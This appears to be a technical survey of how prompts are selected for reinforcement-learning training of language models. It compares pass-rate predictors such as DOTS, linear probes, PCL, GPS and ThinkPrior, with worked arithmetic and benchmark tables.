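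HIVE, the method in *Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), filters prompts in two stages. It first narrows the pool using rewards and response entropy from earlier rollouts, then keeps the half of the remaining candidates with the highest average entropy over the prompt. The second stage took 0.82 seconds per step, while generating rollouts took 147 seconds. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with HIVE averaged 48.8 on six benchmarks. Replacing prompt entropy with prompt length, the share of rare tokens, the density of mathematical symbols or a formatting score lowered the average to between 43.6 and 45.1. But GRESO, which uses reward history alone, reached 48.1 with about 6% more rollouts, so most of HIVE's performance may come from its first stage.

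### Self-ratings and output entropy

Another option is to ask the policy whether it can solve a problem. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models choose between attempting a question and passing it to a stronger system. They counted a mathematics question as solvable if at least one of five attempts was correct. They evaluated the choices with macro F1, which averages performance on solvable and unsolvable questions, so a model can't score well by always making the same choice.

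Four Qwen3 models without special training scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on mathematics, which is close to chance. Two OLMo 2 models scored 0.74 and 0.67. Training Qwen3-4B to assess itself raised its score from 0.51 to 0.80, but the training labels required five attempts at every question.

Asking a stronger model to rate difficulty is no more reliable. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o rated programming problems from their text and labelled 83% of the hard ones easy. Solvability is also the wrong thing to ask about, because a problem that the policy always solves is solvable but produces only silent groups, which provide no training signal. A useful self-rating would have to estimate how often the policy succeeds.

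Output entropy applies the same entropy formula to the tokens of a response. Computing it requires generating one full response, which is one eighth of the generation needed for a group of eight. A policy that spreads probability across several continuations may reach different answers on different attempts, which would produce mixed groups. *DARE* (2026) includes a baseline that uses the policy's entropy as a measure of difficulty and samples high-entropy prompts more often during training.

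Wu, Lu and colleagues found that gradients were largest for prompts with intermediate pass rates and high response entropy. Among prompts of similar difficulty, gradient size rose with entropy. Response entropy may therefore capture some of the difference between right and wrong responses that pass rate doesn't, although a larger gradient doesn't guarantee a better model.

A response is much more informative than the question alone. For Qwen3-4B on mathematics, Yang and colleagues found that untrained signals computed from the question reached a macro F1 of at most 0.57, while the lowest token probability in a single answer reached 0.76 and agreement among five answers reached 0.78. If a verifier is available, however, it can mark the single answer right or wrong with almost no extra compute, which gives direct evidence about the pass rate.

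### The shift in hidden state

Sometimes no verifier is available because nobody has written the correct answers yet. *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents SHIFT, which is designed for this case. It selects a few prompts from an unlabelled pool, so that people need to write answers only for those.

For each prompt, the model writes one response, always choosing the most probable next token. At every token, each layer of the model produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. SHIFT averages the hidden states across layers at the start of the reasoning to get a vector s, and does the same at the end to get e. The score is

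q = log(1 + ‖e − s‖)

where ‖e − s‖ is the length of the difference between the two vectors. SHIFT first picks the prompt with the highest q. After that, it repeatedly picks the prompt with the largest product of q and its distance from the nearest prompt already in the set. This distance compares both the starting states and the shifts, which discourages near-duplicates.

The idea draws on a theory that text in a model's context acts like a small temporary change to its weights. The size of that change might indicate how much the model could learn from the prompt. Wu, Cai and colleagues present the theory as motivation, not proof.

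After training on seven problems selected from 350 in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 62.7% on 150 held-out problems, compared with 53.7% for random selection and 66.0% for training on all 350. A different model, trained on ten questions selected from about 10,200 medical questions, scored 50.4% on MedQA, a medical exam benchmark, compared with 45.3% for random selection. Choosing the questions with the highest perplexity beat random selection on mathematics, at 60.0%, but not on medicine, at 44.0%.

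In a more direct test, they trained the model separately on each of ten problems, the five with the largest shifts and the five with the smallest. The rank correlation between shift and improvement was 0.82. Using only the two extremes tends to inflate a correlation, and they did not test the problems in between.

Jiang and colleagues repeated the mathematics comparison with four training seeds; the original used one. With seven problems and the same model, SHIFT scored 63.9% on MATH-500 and random selection scored 64.0%. SHIFT's score was close to its original result, but random selection scored ten points higher than before. Across six combinations of model, dataset and budget, SHIFT's average lead over random selection was about 0.3 points, which is within the variation between seeds.

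They also found that 26–32% of the single responses never finished, mostly because the model got stuck repeating itself. They therefore tried a version that measures the end state before the repetition starts. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, this version kept only 5 of SHIFT's 56 prompts, yet the average score hardly changed. Since two almost entirely different sets worked about equally well, SHIFT's score probably doesn't identify especially valuable prompts. 46 of SHIFT's original 56 prompts were problems that the model never solved in 16 attempts.

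The LIFT selector needs only the opening of a response. It measures how much including the question raises the log-probability of each token in the opening, then adds up the differences. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill, this cut the tokens needed for selection from 10.05 million to 1.10 million. LIFT beat random selection by about 0.4 points on average. Its score for that model had a rank correlation of 0.77 with prompt length, and the score's link to difficulty disappeared after controlling for length.

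### Fluent but impossible, clumsy but trivial

These features describe the prompt, or how familiar and certain the policy is with the words. A prompt's value depends on how often this policy gets the answer right. Consider two prompts for a small model without a calculator:

- "What is the sum of the digits of 3^2000?"
- "pls giv anser 4 dis: hw mch iz 7 add 5 ???"

The first prompt is a short, ordinary sentence, so its perplexity is likely to be low. But the number has 955 digits, and the model will almost certainly get all eight responses wrong. The second prompt has a high perplexity because of its misspellings, but the model will probably answer 12 every time. Both prompts produce silent groups. A schedule that moves from low to high perplexity would choose the first prompt early, as if it were easy, and leave the second until the end of training, even though it is much easier. Correcting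 the spelling would lower the second prompt's perplexity but leave its pass rate about the same.

Even a perfect ranking from easy to hard wouldn't show which prompts fall in the *useful band*, the range of pass rates in which a prompt is likely to give a mixed group. On MATH-500, that band would include fairly typical problems for Qwen2.5-Math but only the hardest ones for DeepSeek-R1-Distill. Finding the band requires some results from the policy itself.

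### Variety across the set

Scoring prompts one at a time can also fill a training set with near-copies of the same problem. IRDS, the method of Li, Zhang and colleagues, addresses this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. IRDS groups the features into 256 clusters, such as circle geometry or polynomial roots, and describes each problem by how strongly it activates each cluster.

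It then builds the set greedily. If φ is the vector that describes a candidate and A is a matrix that summarises the problems chosen so far, adding the candidate gains

log(1 + φᵀA⁻¹φ)

Suppose A starts as the identity matrix and every φ has length 1. The first problem gains log 2, or 0.69. A copy of it would then gain log 1.5, or 0.41, while a problem with no overlap would still gain 0.69.

Once the autoencoder is trained, describing a prompt takes one pass over its text. The full method takes more compute because it also weights problems by difficulty and by the expected value of p(1 − p), which it estimates from eight rollouts for every prompt in the pool. It adds a smaller component based on gradients.

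IRDS had the highest average score on all three models: 22.6 for Llama-3.1-8B, 54.2 for Qwen3-1.7B and 67.0 for Qwen3-4B. On Qwen3-4B, the method from *Towards High Data Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025), which selects for diversity, influence and difficulty, scored 62.8. Removing parts of IRDS on that model shows how much each one contributed:

| Version of IRDS | Qwen3-4B average |
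|---|---|
| Full method | 67.0 |
| Gradient features in place of autoencoder clusters | 62.5 |
| Each problem scored separately | 60.4 |
| No p(1 − p) weight | 47.9 |

Choosing problems as a set added 6.6 points to the score, but removing the weight based on rollouts lowered it by 19.1, to below the 56.2 that random selection scored. Selecting for varied wording without information about difficulty also did worse than random selection. In the SHIFT experiments on mathematics, two methods that spread their seven picks across different kinds of question text scored 44.7% and 47.3%, compared with 53.7% for random selection.

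## Training a predictor of pass rate

A predictor can learn from rollouts on some prompts and then estimate the pass rate of others. Every GRPO step produces suitable training data in the form of a batch of prompts with scored responses. But one prompt's results give only a rough label for its pass rate. If the policy solves a problem 60% of the time, a group of eight responses will usually contain from three to seven correct ones.

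Rough labels are good enough because their errors cancel out over many prompts. Suppose a predictor outputs q for a prompt whose true pass rate is p, and the label is a single attempt, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The expected squared error is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the error is smallest when q equals p, even though the label is always 0 or 1. Binary cross-entropy, the other common loss, is also smallest there.

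The predictor also needs information about the current policy. This can come from the policy's results on a few reference prompts, from its hidden state, or from continually training the predictor on the policy's latest rollouts.

### Similarity to a measured reference set

A policy that fails one problem about a circle inside a rhombus will probably struggle with another. *Improving Data Efficiency for LLM Reinforcement Fine-tuning Through Difficulty-targeted Online Data Selection* (Sun, Shen et al., 2025) introduces DOTS, a selection method based on this idea.

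DOTS draws a reference set of K prompts at random, usually 256, and the policy writes eight rollouts for each. An embedding model converts the text of every prompt into a vector of h numbers. For a new prompt with vector z, the weight on reference prompt i is

a_i = exp(z·z_i/√h) / Σ_j exp(z·z_j/√h)

The weights add up to 1, and the most similar reference prompts get the largest ones. The estimate is the weighted average of the measured pass rates, Σ a_i p_i. (DOTS itself works with failure rates, 1 − p, which comes to the same thing.)

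Suppose the new prompt asks for the radius of a circle inscribed in a rhombus, and there are only three reference prompts. The problems below come from an example in the paper, but the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short.

| Reference prompt | z·z_i/√h | Weight | Measured pass rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perimeter of a rhombus, from a point on its inscribed circle | 2 | 0.705 | 1/8 | 0.088 |
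| Radius of a circle that touches two others | 1 | 0.259 | 4/8 | 0.130 |
| Change in revenue after a milk carton shrinks | −1 | 0.035 | 7/8 | 0.031 |

The estimated pass rate is 0.249. If the policy later improves to 3/8, 6/8 and 8/8 on the reference prompts, the weights stay the same and the estimate rises to 0.494, although the policy has never attempted the new problem.

An average over many prompts tends towards the middle, so DOTS finishes with a calibration step. It multiplies the log-odds of the estimate, log(p/(1 − p)), by w and adds an offset b. A small network computes w and b from the mean and spread of the reference results. With w = 1.5 and b = 0, the estimate of 0.249 becomes 0.160.

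In the paper's example, with 256 reference prompts, the rhombus perimeter problem received 49% of the weight and the milk problem almost none. DOTS predicted a pass rate of 0.093 for the new problem, and the policy's actual pass rate was 0.

The embedding model is a frozen 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with a small trainable adapter network on top. Sun, Shen and colleagues trained the adapter and the calibration network with binary cross-entropy on results from language models that they did not later use as the policy. The adapter therefore learns which problems tend to be hard for the same models, and the reference rollouts provide the information about the current policy.

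The adapter accounts for most of the accuracy. Across six combinations of policy and dataset, the predictions had an average Pearson correlation of 0.70 to 0.78 with measured difficulty (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation). The same embeddings without the adapter or calibration reached only 0.07 to 0.27, so two problems on the same topic can differ in difficulty.

One way to judge a correlation of 0.7 is to compare it with what a few rollouts of the prompt itself would achieve. If pass rates in a pool are spread evenly from 0 to 1, their variance is 1/12, and chance adds an average of 1/(6n) to the variance of the share correct in n rollouts. The correlation between that share and the true pass rate is then √(n/(n + 2)), or 0.58 for one rollout, 0.77 for three and 0.89 for eight. Since the DOTS labels came from eight rollouts, even a perfect predictor would have scored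 about 0.89. Allowing for that limit, DOTS is about as accurate as three to seven rollouts. This somewhat overstates DOTS's accuracy if many pass rates are near 0 or 1, because a single rollout is more informative about such prompts.

DOTS stores the embeddings and can score 10,000 prompts in 1.71 seconds. Generating the reference rollouts takes much longer. With 512 prompts per training step and a new selection every two steps, measuring 256 reference prompts adds a quarter to the rollouts that plain GRPO generates. Sun, Shen and colleagues also train on the reference prompts near the target difficulty, which cuts generation by 4–12% per step. A reference set of 128 prompts gave similar training results.

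DOTS selected 25.4% more prompts with mixed groups than plain GRPO did. The full system reached plain GRPO's final score in 23–62% less time, but it also reused old rollouts, so prediction accounts for only part of the saving.

### Linear probes on the hidden state

The policy's own processing of a prompt may offer more direct evidence than its results on similar prompts. The hidden state at the last prompt token draws on the whole question, and the policy computes it before writing anything. A linear probe multiplies each number in this state by a learned weight and adds up the results:

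p̂ = w·h + b

Here h is the hidden state, w is the vector of weights and b is a constant. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Because h contains thousands of numbers, each with its own weight, the probe could memorise its training prompts without this penalty. Scoring a new prompt takes one pass of the policy over its text.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes on about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a school mathematics competition. They labelled each problem with the share of rollouts that answered it correctly, using 50 rollouts for the smaller models and five for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning settings. They chose the layer, penalty size and token position by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The candidate token positions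 were the last few tokens of the template around the prompt.

They report Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the values. It is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks instead of the values themselves. If a probe ranks four problems 1, 2, 3, 4 and their measured ranks are 1, 3, 2, 4, the rank correlation is 0.8.

For both the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Math, the probe's rank correlation with pass rate was 0.64. A linear model based on the question's words, with rarer words weighted more heavily, reached 0.47, and question length reached 0.27. If pass rates are evenly spread, 0.64 is better than one rollout would give and slightly worse than two, though the probe needs only one pass over the text.

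The probe worked less well when the model reasoned for longer. For predictions of success or failure, Lugoloobi and colleagues report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen solved problem has a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if two solved problems score 0.9 and 0.6 and two failed ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the solved problem scores higher in three of the four pairings of a solved problem with a failed one, so the AUC is 0.75.

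The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20B. The rank correlations come from the AMC problems. The other columns are averages over three mathematics benchmarks, where the most common of five answers counts as the model's answer.

| Reasoning setting | Accuracy | Rank correlation, linear probe | AUC, linear probe | AUC, small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
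| High | 92.0% | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that at the high setting the hidden state still contains the information about success, but in a form that a linear probe can't extract. The small neural network's AUC of 0.76 supports this. But on the AMC pass rates, the rank correlation of the same kind of network fell from 0.44 at the low setting to 0.11 at the high one.

Some of the decline may come from the labels. As a model solves more problems, more of them tie at five correct answers out of five, leaving fewer real differences to predict. The word-based model also got worse, from 0.42 to 0.25, although the questions hadn't changed. Probes for human difficulty ratings stayed at 0.83 or 0.84 at every setting, so the hidden state still contained plenty of information about the problem even as this model's performance on it became harder to predict.

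The hidden state predicts results least well for policies that write thousands of tokens per response, even though prediction could save the most training compute on them.

Probes also work on code. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 444 programming tasks from LiveCodeBench. The model wrote one program per task, and 40.1% passed their tests. The probe compressed the 2,560 numbers of the hidden state into a smaller set that kept 95% of their variance, then used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Over 50 random splits into training and test tasks, its average AUC was 0.881, while prompt length alone gave 0.657.

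To check whether the probe was mostly measuring length, Di Cicco fitted a straight line predicting each of the 2,560 numbers from prompt length, then subtracted the prediction. The AUC fell only to 0.842. The study doesn't compare the probe with the easy, medium and hard labels that LiveCodeBench provides. Word statistics can also be a strong baseline on this benchmark. Their AUC was as high as 0.86 in experiments by Lugoloobi and colleagues, where the best probe reached 0.91.

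A high AUC on single attempts is also weak evidence that a probe can identify prompts that will give mixed groups. If pass rates were evenly spread and answers randomly sampled, even a perfect predictor would reach an AUC of only about 0.83. A score of 0.881 is possible only because many of the tasks nearly always pass or nearly always fail. Of the 266 tasks that Qwen3-4B failed at first, it solved just 20 within four more attempts, even though it was given the error messages. A probe can have a high AUC by separating hopeless tasks from easy ones, but neither kind produces mixed groups. To find prompts with intermediate pass rates, a probe needs to be trained to predict pass rates, and measured accuracy on that target is lower.

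### A value model trained beside the policy

Both probe studies tested models with fixed weights. The value model that Gao and colleagues use in Prompt Curriculum Learning (PCL) keeps training throughout the run, so it can follow the policy as it changes. It is itself a language model that takes in a prompt and outputs an expected reward V(x). In the main experiments, each training step went as follows:

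1. The system draws 2,048 candidate prompts from the dataset.
2. The value model computes V(x) for each candidate in one forward pass, without generating any text.
3. The system keeps the 512 prompts with V(x) closest to 0.5.
4. The policy writes 16 responses to each of them, and their rewards update the policy.
5. The same rewards update the value model.

The last step minimises the squared difference between each prediction and the average reward of that prompt's responses:

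Σ_i (V(x_i) − (1/16) Σ_j r_ij)²

Here r_ij is the reward for response j to prompt i. Suppose the value model predicted 0.50 for a prompt and the policy got 13 of 16 responses right, a pass rate of 0.8125. The squared error is 0.098, and the update raises the prediction for that prompt. It will usually raise the predictions for similar prompts too, because the same weights produce them. PCL therefore needs no rollouts beyond those the policy trains on. Its predictions lag one update behind the policy, which matters little if each update is small.

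According to Papernotes' summary of Gao and colleagues, the value model explained about as much of the variation in pass rates as an estimate from three rollouts would. If pass rates are evenly spread, a three-rollout estimate is typically off by about 0.24, so a prompt with a predicted pass rate of 0.5 could easily have a true one of 0.3 or 0.7. At G = 8, a prompt with either of those pass rates would still give a mixed group 94% of the time. An error of that size therefore matters little near the middle of the range, but near 0 or 1 it can make a prompt that would rarely give a mixed group look useful.

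Gao and colleagues report that PCL found prompts of intermediate difficulty 12.1 times faster than rollout-based filtering on MATH and 16.9 times faster on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition problems. These speedups apply only to finding prompts, not to the whole training run. The value model also takes up memory and needs its own training, but a probe with a few thousand weights mostly avoids both.

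PCL has become a standard baseline for later predictors, including *Actor-Curator* (2026), which reports better results than PCL with a 3-billion-parameter policy.

### A small model trained on every prompt's results

A predictor that runs alongside the policy doesn't have to be a language model. In *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced Generalizable Predictive Prompt Selection (GPS), which has only 20 million parameters. Their earlier method, MoPPS, keeps a separate estimate for each prompt, so the policy's results on one problem don't affect the estimate for any other. That is a serious limitation with a large dataset such as DeepScaleR, which takes about 157 steps to go through once with uniform sampling at 256 prompts per step.

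GPS predicts a prompt's pass rate from two inputs. The first is an embedding of the prompt from WordLlama, a fast tool for converting text into vectors. This embedding doesn't change as the policy improves, so the second input is a vector z that summarises the policy's recent results. A small network computes z from the latest batch of prompts and their success rates, and a second network combines z with the prompt's embedding to make the prediction.

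The predictor has to estimate z before the policy attempts the new batch. GPS therefore trains two versions of the summary, one from the previous batch alone and one that uses the new results. It maximises

E[log p(new results | z)] − KL(q(z | new batch) ‖ p(z | previous batch))

The first term is larger when z leads to accurate predictions of the new results. The second is a penalty that grows as the summary made with the new results differs more from the one made without them. Together they train the network to predict how the policy will do next. To score a prompt, GPS draws several values of z from the summary based on the previous batch and averages the predictions.

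Qu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for sharing results. Let p_own be the best possible prediction from a prompt's own history and p_all the best possible prediction from the history of every prompt. The expected squared errors satisfy

error(p_all) = error(p_own) − E[(p_all − p_own)²]

The last term can't be negative, so extra history never makes the best possible prediction worse. But a small network may not come close to that prediction, so the benefit still has to be confirmed by experiment.

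In the GPS experiments, predicted success rates had a statistically significant rank correlation with measured ones within a few training steps, well before the policy had gone through the dataset once. The correlation rose as more results came in, and on uniformly drawn prompts it was consistently higher than MoPPS's. A simple estimate from embedding similarity under a fixed policy had a correlation of only about 0.2, close to what the DOTS experiments found without the adapter. Removing z from GPS made training less effective.

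GPS can also handle continuous rewards. Qu and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless responses, and had GPS predict the average reward for each prompt. The rank correlation was between 0.7 and 0.8, and training was 1.24 times faster than with uniform sampling. But an average reward doesn't measure how widely the scores differ within a group. They had GPS predict the reward variance instead in another test, which used continuous rewards for reasoning steps.

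GPS picks prompts with predicted pass rates near 0.5 and favours ones that differ from each other and from the previous batch. This variety helps the predictor as well as the policy. A predictor that learns only from the prompts it selects can become less accurate on the rest, and the policy then never tries the prompts that would correct the predictor's errors. Removing the preference for variety lowered the share of mixed groups and the policy's performance.

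Across mathematics and the Countdown arithmetic puzzle, GPS reached the same performance as uniform sampling 1.4 to 2.0 times faster, measured in training steps. It used 66–69% fewer rollouts than dynamic sampling and performed about as well. Predicting pass rates, selecting prompts and updating the predictor took about 1.6 seconds per step on DeepScaleR, while generating rollouts took 157 seconds for a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and 290 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter one. With a million candidate prompts, the same three operations still took less than 16 seconds.

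GPS reduces training time less than it reduces the number of training steps. A full run with the 7-billion-parameter policy took 49 hours with GPS, compared with 40 for uniform sampling, 50 for PCL and 77 for dynamic sampling. Qu and colleagues attribute the extra time over uniform sampling to longer responses, which prompts of intermediate difficulty tend to produce. GPS can still save time if the developer stops training once the policy reaches a given score.

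### Labels, unseen prompts and new domains

The published accuracy figures come from different policies, datasets and kinds of label, so they don't give a reliable ranking of the four designs. The differences in how much compute the designs use are clearer.

| Predictor | Labels | Cost of scoring a prompt | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOTS | Eight rollouts for each of 256 reference prompts, every two steps, plus earlier results from other models | About 0.17 milliseconds, with stored embeddings | Correlation of 0.70–0.78 |
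| Linear probe | Five or 50 rollouts per problem in mathematics, one attempt per task in code | One pass of the policy over the prompt | Rank correlation of 0.40–0.64 in mathematics, AUC of 0.881 in code |
| PCL | The policy's training rollouts | One pass of the value model over the prompt | Similar to three rollouts |
| GPS | The policy's training rollouts | About 0.04 milliseconds, including selection and the predictor's update | Rank correlation of 0.7–0.8 for preference rewards |

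The AMC probes used the most labels, with 50 rollouts for each of 4,000 problems. The policy takes almost 100 training steps with GPS to generate that many rollouts (200,000). A probe for practical use would need far fewer, because a single attempt at a problem can serve as its label. For a fixed number of rollouts, one attempt at each of many problems usually trains a better predictor than many attempts at a few. Repeated attempts are more useful for testing, where they reduce the noise in the measured accuracy.

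PCL and GPS suit a long GRPO run because they get their labels from normal training, but they start with little or no information about the policy. DOTS can make useful predictions from the first step because its adapter has already learned from other models, but it continues to need reference rollouts. A probe suits a single round of selection before training, such as choosing prompts for DPO. Once the policy's weights change, its hidden states change too, so the probe may need new labels.

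As with the features that take little compute, a good ranking isn't enough to find the useful band. Suppose a predictor outputs the square of the true pass rate. Its rank correlation is perfect, but prompts with an output of 0.5 have a true pass rate of about 0.71. Comparing the average prediction with the average measured pass rate in each range of predictions would reveal this error.

All four designs can score a prompt that the policy has never attempted, though they work best when the prompt resembles the training data. After training, Qu and colleagues used GPS to predict results on benchmarks it had not seen. The rank correlation was statistically significant on most of them, but weaker on subjects far from the training data. Using the predictions to decide how many responses to generate for each problem cut generation by up to 36.4% with no loss of performance.

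There is otherwise little evidence that predictors transfer to new domains. Sun, Shen and colleagues trained a new predictor for science, so their results show that the method works there but not that their mathematics predictor would have worked. In a run that mixed mathematics and code, GPS learned from both and improved the policy's average score in both. For a mixed training set, the safest approach is to train the predictor on labels from every domain and measure its accuracy separately in each. Rollouts for about 100 prompts from a new domain are enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.7 from one near zero.

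## Using a smaller model's results, and whether they carry over to a larger one

Predictors that learn only from the policy's own rollouts have no information about the policy when training starts. During this *cold start*, the system chooses prompts almost blindly, and many of its rollouts go into silent groups. A developer can start instead with results from a *proxy model*, a smaller or different model whose results stand in for the policy's. If the proxy has already attempted every prompt, its pass rates give a first guess at the policy's. Its responses usually take less compute to generate than the policy's, and the developer can reuse them in every later run on the same prompts.

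The guess is useful only if the same prompts are of intermediate difficulty for both models.

### From 16 attempts to a first estimate

ThinkPrior, which Sha and colleagues published in September 2026, uses a 3-billion-parameter model to choose prompts for a 7-billion-parameter one. The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the prompts were 250 problems from MATH. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote 16 responses to each problem, 4,000 in total, and a verifier marked them. If s is the share of correct responses, the policy's pass rate on that problem starts with a Beta distribution whose two numbers are

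α = 4s + 0.001 and β = 4(1 − s) + 0.001

The 16 attempts count as only about four because they come from a different model. The 0.001 keeps both numbers above zero when the small model always or never solves a problem.

At each step, the system computes the expected mixed-outcome probability, E[U(p)], for every problem and selects the eight with the highest values. The policy generates eight rollouts for each. If C of them are correct, the system adds C to α and 8 − C to β, so the policy's own results gradually replace the borrowed ones.

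The table follows one invented problem through this process, ignoring the 0.001.

| Latest result | α | β | Estimated pass rate | E[U(p)] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model solves 4 of 16 | 1 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.721 |
| Policy solves 3 of 8 | 4 | 8 | 0.33 | 0.913 |
| Policy solves 8 of 8 | 12 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.963 |
| Policy solves 8 of 8 again | 20 | 8 | 0.71 | 0.905 |

After one group, the policy's eight attempts already outweigh the small model's four. The third row shows a weakness of adding up counts. That group was silent, yet the problem's score rose, because the earlier failures still count and the estimate is now closer to one half. The score would fall below its starting value of 0.721 only after five all-correct groups in a row.

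### Fewer silent groups, similar accuracy

Sha and colleagues compared ThinkPrior with uniform sampling and with GRESO and MoPPS, two selectors that rely on the policy's reward history. They also ran ThinkPrior without the small model, starting every problem at Beta(1,1). The figures are averages over three runs of 60 steps.

| Selection method | Silent groups in the first ten steps | Final accuracy on MATH-500 |
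|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 37.9% | 54.5% |
| GRESO | 41.3% | 52.5% |
| MoPPS | 42.5% | 56.1% |
| ThinkPrior without the small model | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| ThinkPrior | 13.8% | 56.1% |

The small model accounts for only part of the drop from 37.9% to 13.8%. Even without it, the selector quickly learns to return to problems that have just given well-mixed groups. In a larger, more reliable comparison, with 16 runs of each version, adding the small model's results cut early silent groups by 55%, from 23.8% to 10.6%. This is roughly half of the total improvement over uniform sampling.

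The 16 runs showed no clear change in accuracy. ThinkPrior averaged 0.7 points higher on MATH-500 than the version without the small model, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 3.5 points. The early reduction in silent groups also appeared with a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter policy, where the rate fell from 14.2% to 6.7%, but accuracy was slightly lower.

The head start fades as the policy's own results accumulate. On the pool of 250 problems, the gap had narrowed by about step 40. Over the full 60 steps, ThinkPrior put 968 responses into silent groups, slightly more than the 885 for the version without the small model. A larger pool preserved more of the benefit. With 1,200 problems and 200 steps, ThinkPrior wasted 5,085 of 12,800 responses, compared with 6,099 for the other version, although the results of individual runs overlapped.

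ThinkPrior can also supply candidates for dynamic sampling, which then discards any remaining silent groups. The combination used 10.6% fewer policy rollouts than dynamic sampling alone and reached the same average accuracy, 60.5%. The net reduction in compute is smaller, because the small model also had to generate 4,000 responses.

### What carried over from the 3B model

To see how well the small model's results matched the policy's, Sha and colleagues had the policy attempt each of the 250 problems 32 times. The rank correlation between the two sets of pass rates was 0.62. It was 0.38 among the 76 problems in the useful band, which they defined as problems with a mixed-outcome probability above 0.8. At G = 8, those are problems with pass rates between about 0.18 and 0.82.

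Some of that decline is unavoidable because pass rates inside the band are closer together, so random variation across the 16 and 32 attempts obscures more of their order. But the decline still means that much of the 0.62 came from separating very easy problems from very hard ones, neither of which is much use to a selector.

The extreme scores were a bigger problem. Of the 76 useful problems, 21 had a small-model score of exactly zero or one. The formula gives such problems an expected mixed-outcome probability of about 0.001, which puts them at the very bottom of the ranking. Grouping all 250 problems by the small model's results shows where the errors were:

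| 3B model's result in 16 attempts | Problems | In the policy's useful band | Share useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never correct | 99 | 8 | 8% |
| Sometimes correct | 132 | 55 | 42% |
| Always correct | 19 | 13 | 68% |

Problems that the 3B model always solved were more likely to be useful than those it sometimes solved, but ThinkPrior ranked the always-solved problems last.

The reason is that the smaller model was better at math at this point. It had already gone through instruction training, and 25% of its attempts were correct on average. The policy was a base model without that training, and it averaged about 15%. Problems that were trivial for the 3B model were therefore often of medium difficulty for the policy. Parameter count is a poor predictor of pass rates when two models have had different training.

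These errors need not be permanent. In the run that Sha and colleagues recorded, the policy had attempted 69 of the 76 useful problems by step 30, including at least 14 of the 21 with extreme scores. The other seven useful problems may have come up later or not at all. ThinkPrior has no sampling floor (a minimum probability of drawing each prompt), so it does not guarantee that a badly underrated problem will be drawn.

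The smallest proxy was good enough, at least on this pool, and a bigger one didn't help much. Proxies with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters led to similar shares of early silent groups (10.6%, 11.3% and 10.0%), in two runs each.

### Why the right order isn't enough

Suppose a large policy is better than the small model at every problem by the same amount, in the sense that its log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), are always higher by 2. The two models then rank all problems identically, and the rank correlation is 1. The small model's results would still lead the system to the wrong prompts:

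| Small model's pass rate | U(p) if the policy were the same | Policy's pass rate | Policy's actual U(p) at G = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.570 | 0.45 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.88 | 0.638 |
| 0.9 | 0.570 | 0.985 | 0.113 |

Someone choosing by the small model's results would pick the problem in the second row, but the best choice for the larger model is the problem in the first row, which the small model nearly always fails. Switching to the larger model moves the problems along the scale without changing which is harder. Mixed groups still come from the same region near the middle of the scale, but different problems are now in that region.

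A uniform shift is easy to correct because every problem needs the same adjustment, and a small sample of the policy's own results is enough to estimate it. An uneven shift is harder to correct. If the policy has improved at algebra but not at geometry, no single adjustment will be right for both.

### Item response theory

The example above is a simple case of item response theory, which psychologists developed to score exams. The theory gives each test-taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, both on the same scale. In its simplest version, the one-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer satisfies

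log(p/(1 − p)) = θ − b

A model with ability θ = 0 solves a problem of difficulty 1 about 27% of the time, and a model with θ = 3 solves it about 88% of the time. Switching models changes θ, which shifts the log-odds of solving each problem by the same amount.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) treats language models as the test-takers. It collects right and wrong answers from many models and finds the model abilities and problem difficulties that best fit all the results. Because each problem's estimated difficulty depends on many models, one model's peculiar weakness has less influence on it.

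A two-parameter version adds a slope a for each problem:

log(p/(1 − p)) = a(θ − b)

On a problem with a steep slope, success depends heavily on ability, while on one with a shallow slope, weak models sometimes succeed and strong ones sometimes fail. Because slopes differ, even the order of problems from easy to hard may not carry over from a weak model to a strong one. Suppose problem A has slope a = 0.5 and difficulty b = 0, and problem B has a = 2 and b = 1. A model with ability 0 solves A 50% of the time and B 12% of the time. A model with ability 2 solves A 73% of the time and B 88% of the time, so B is easier for that model.

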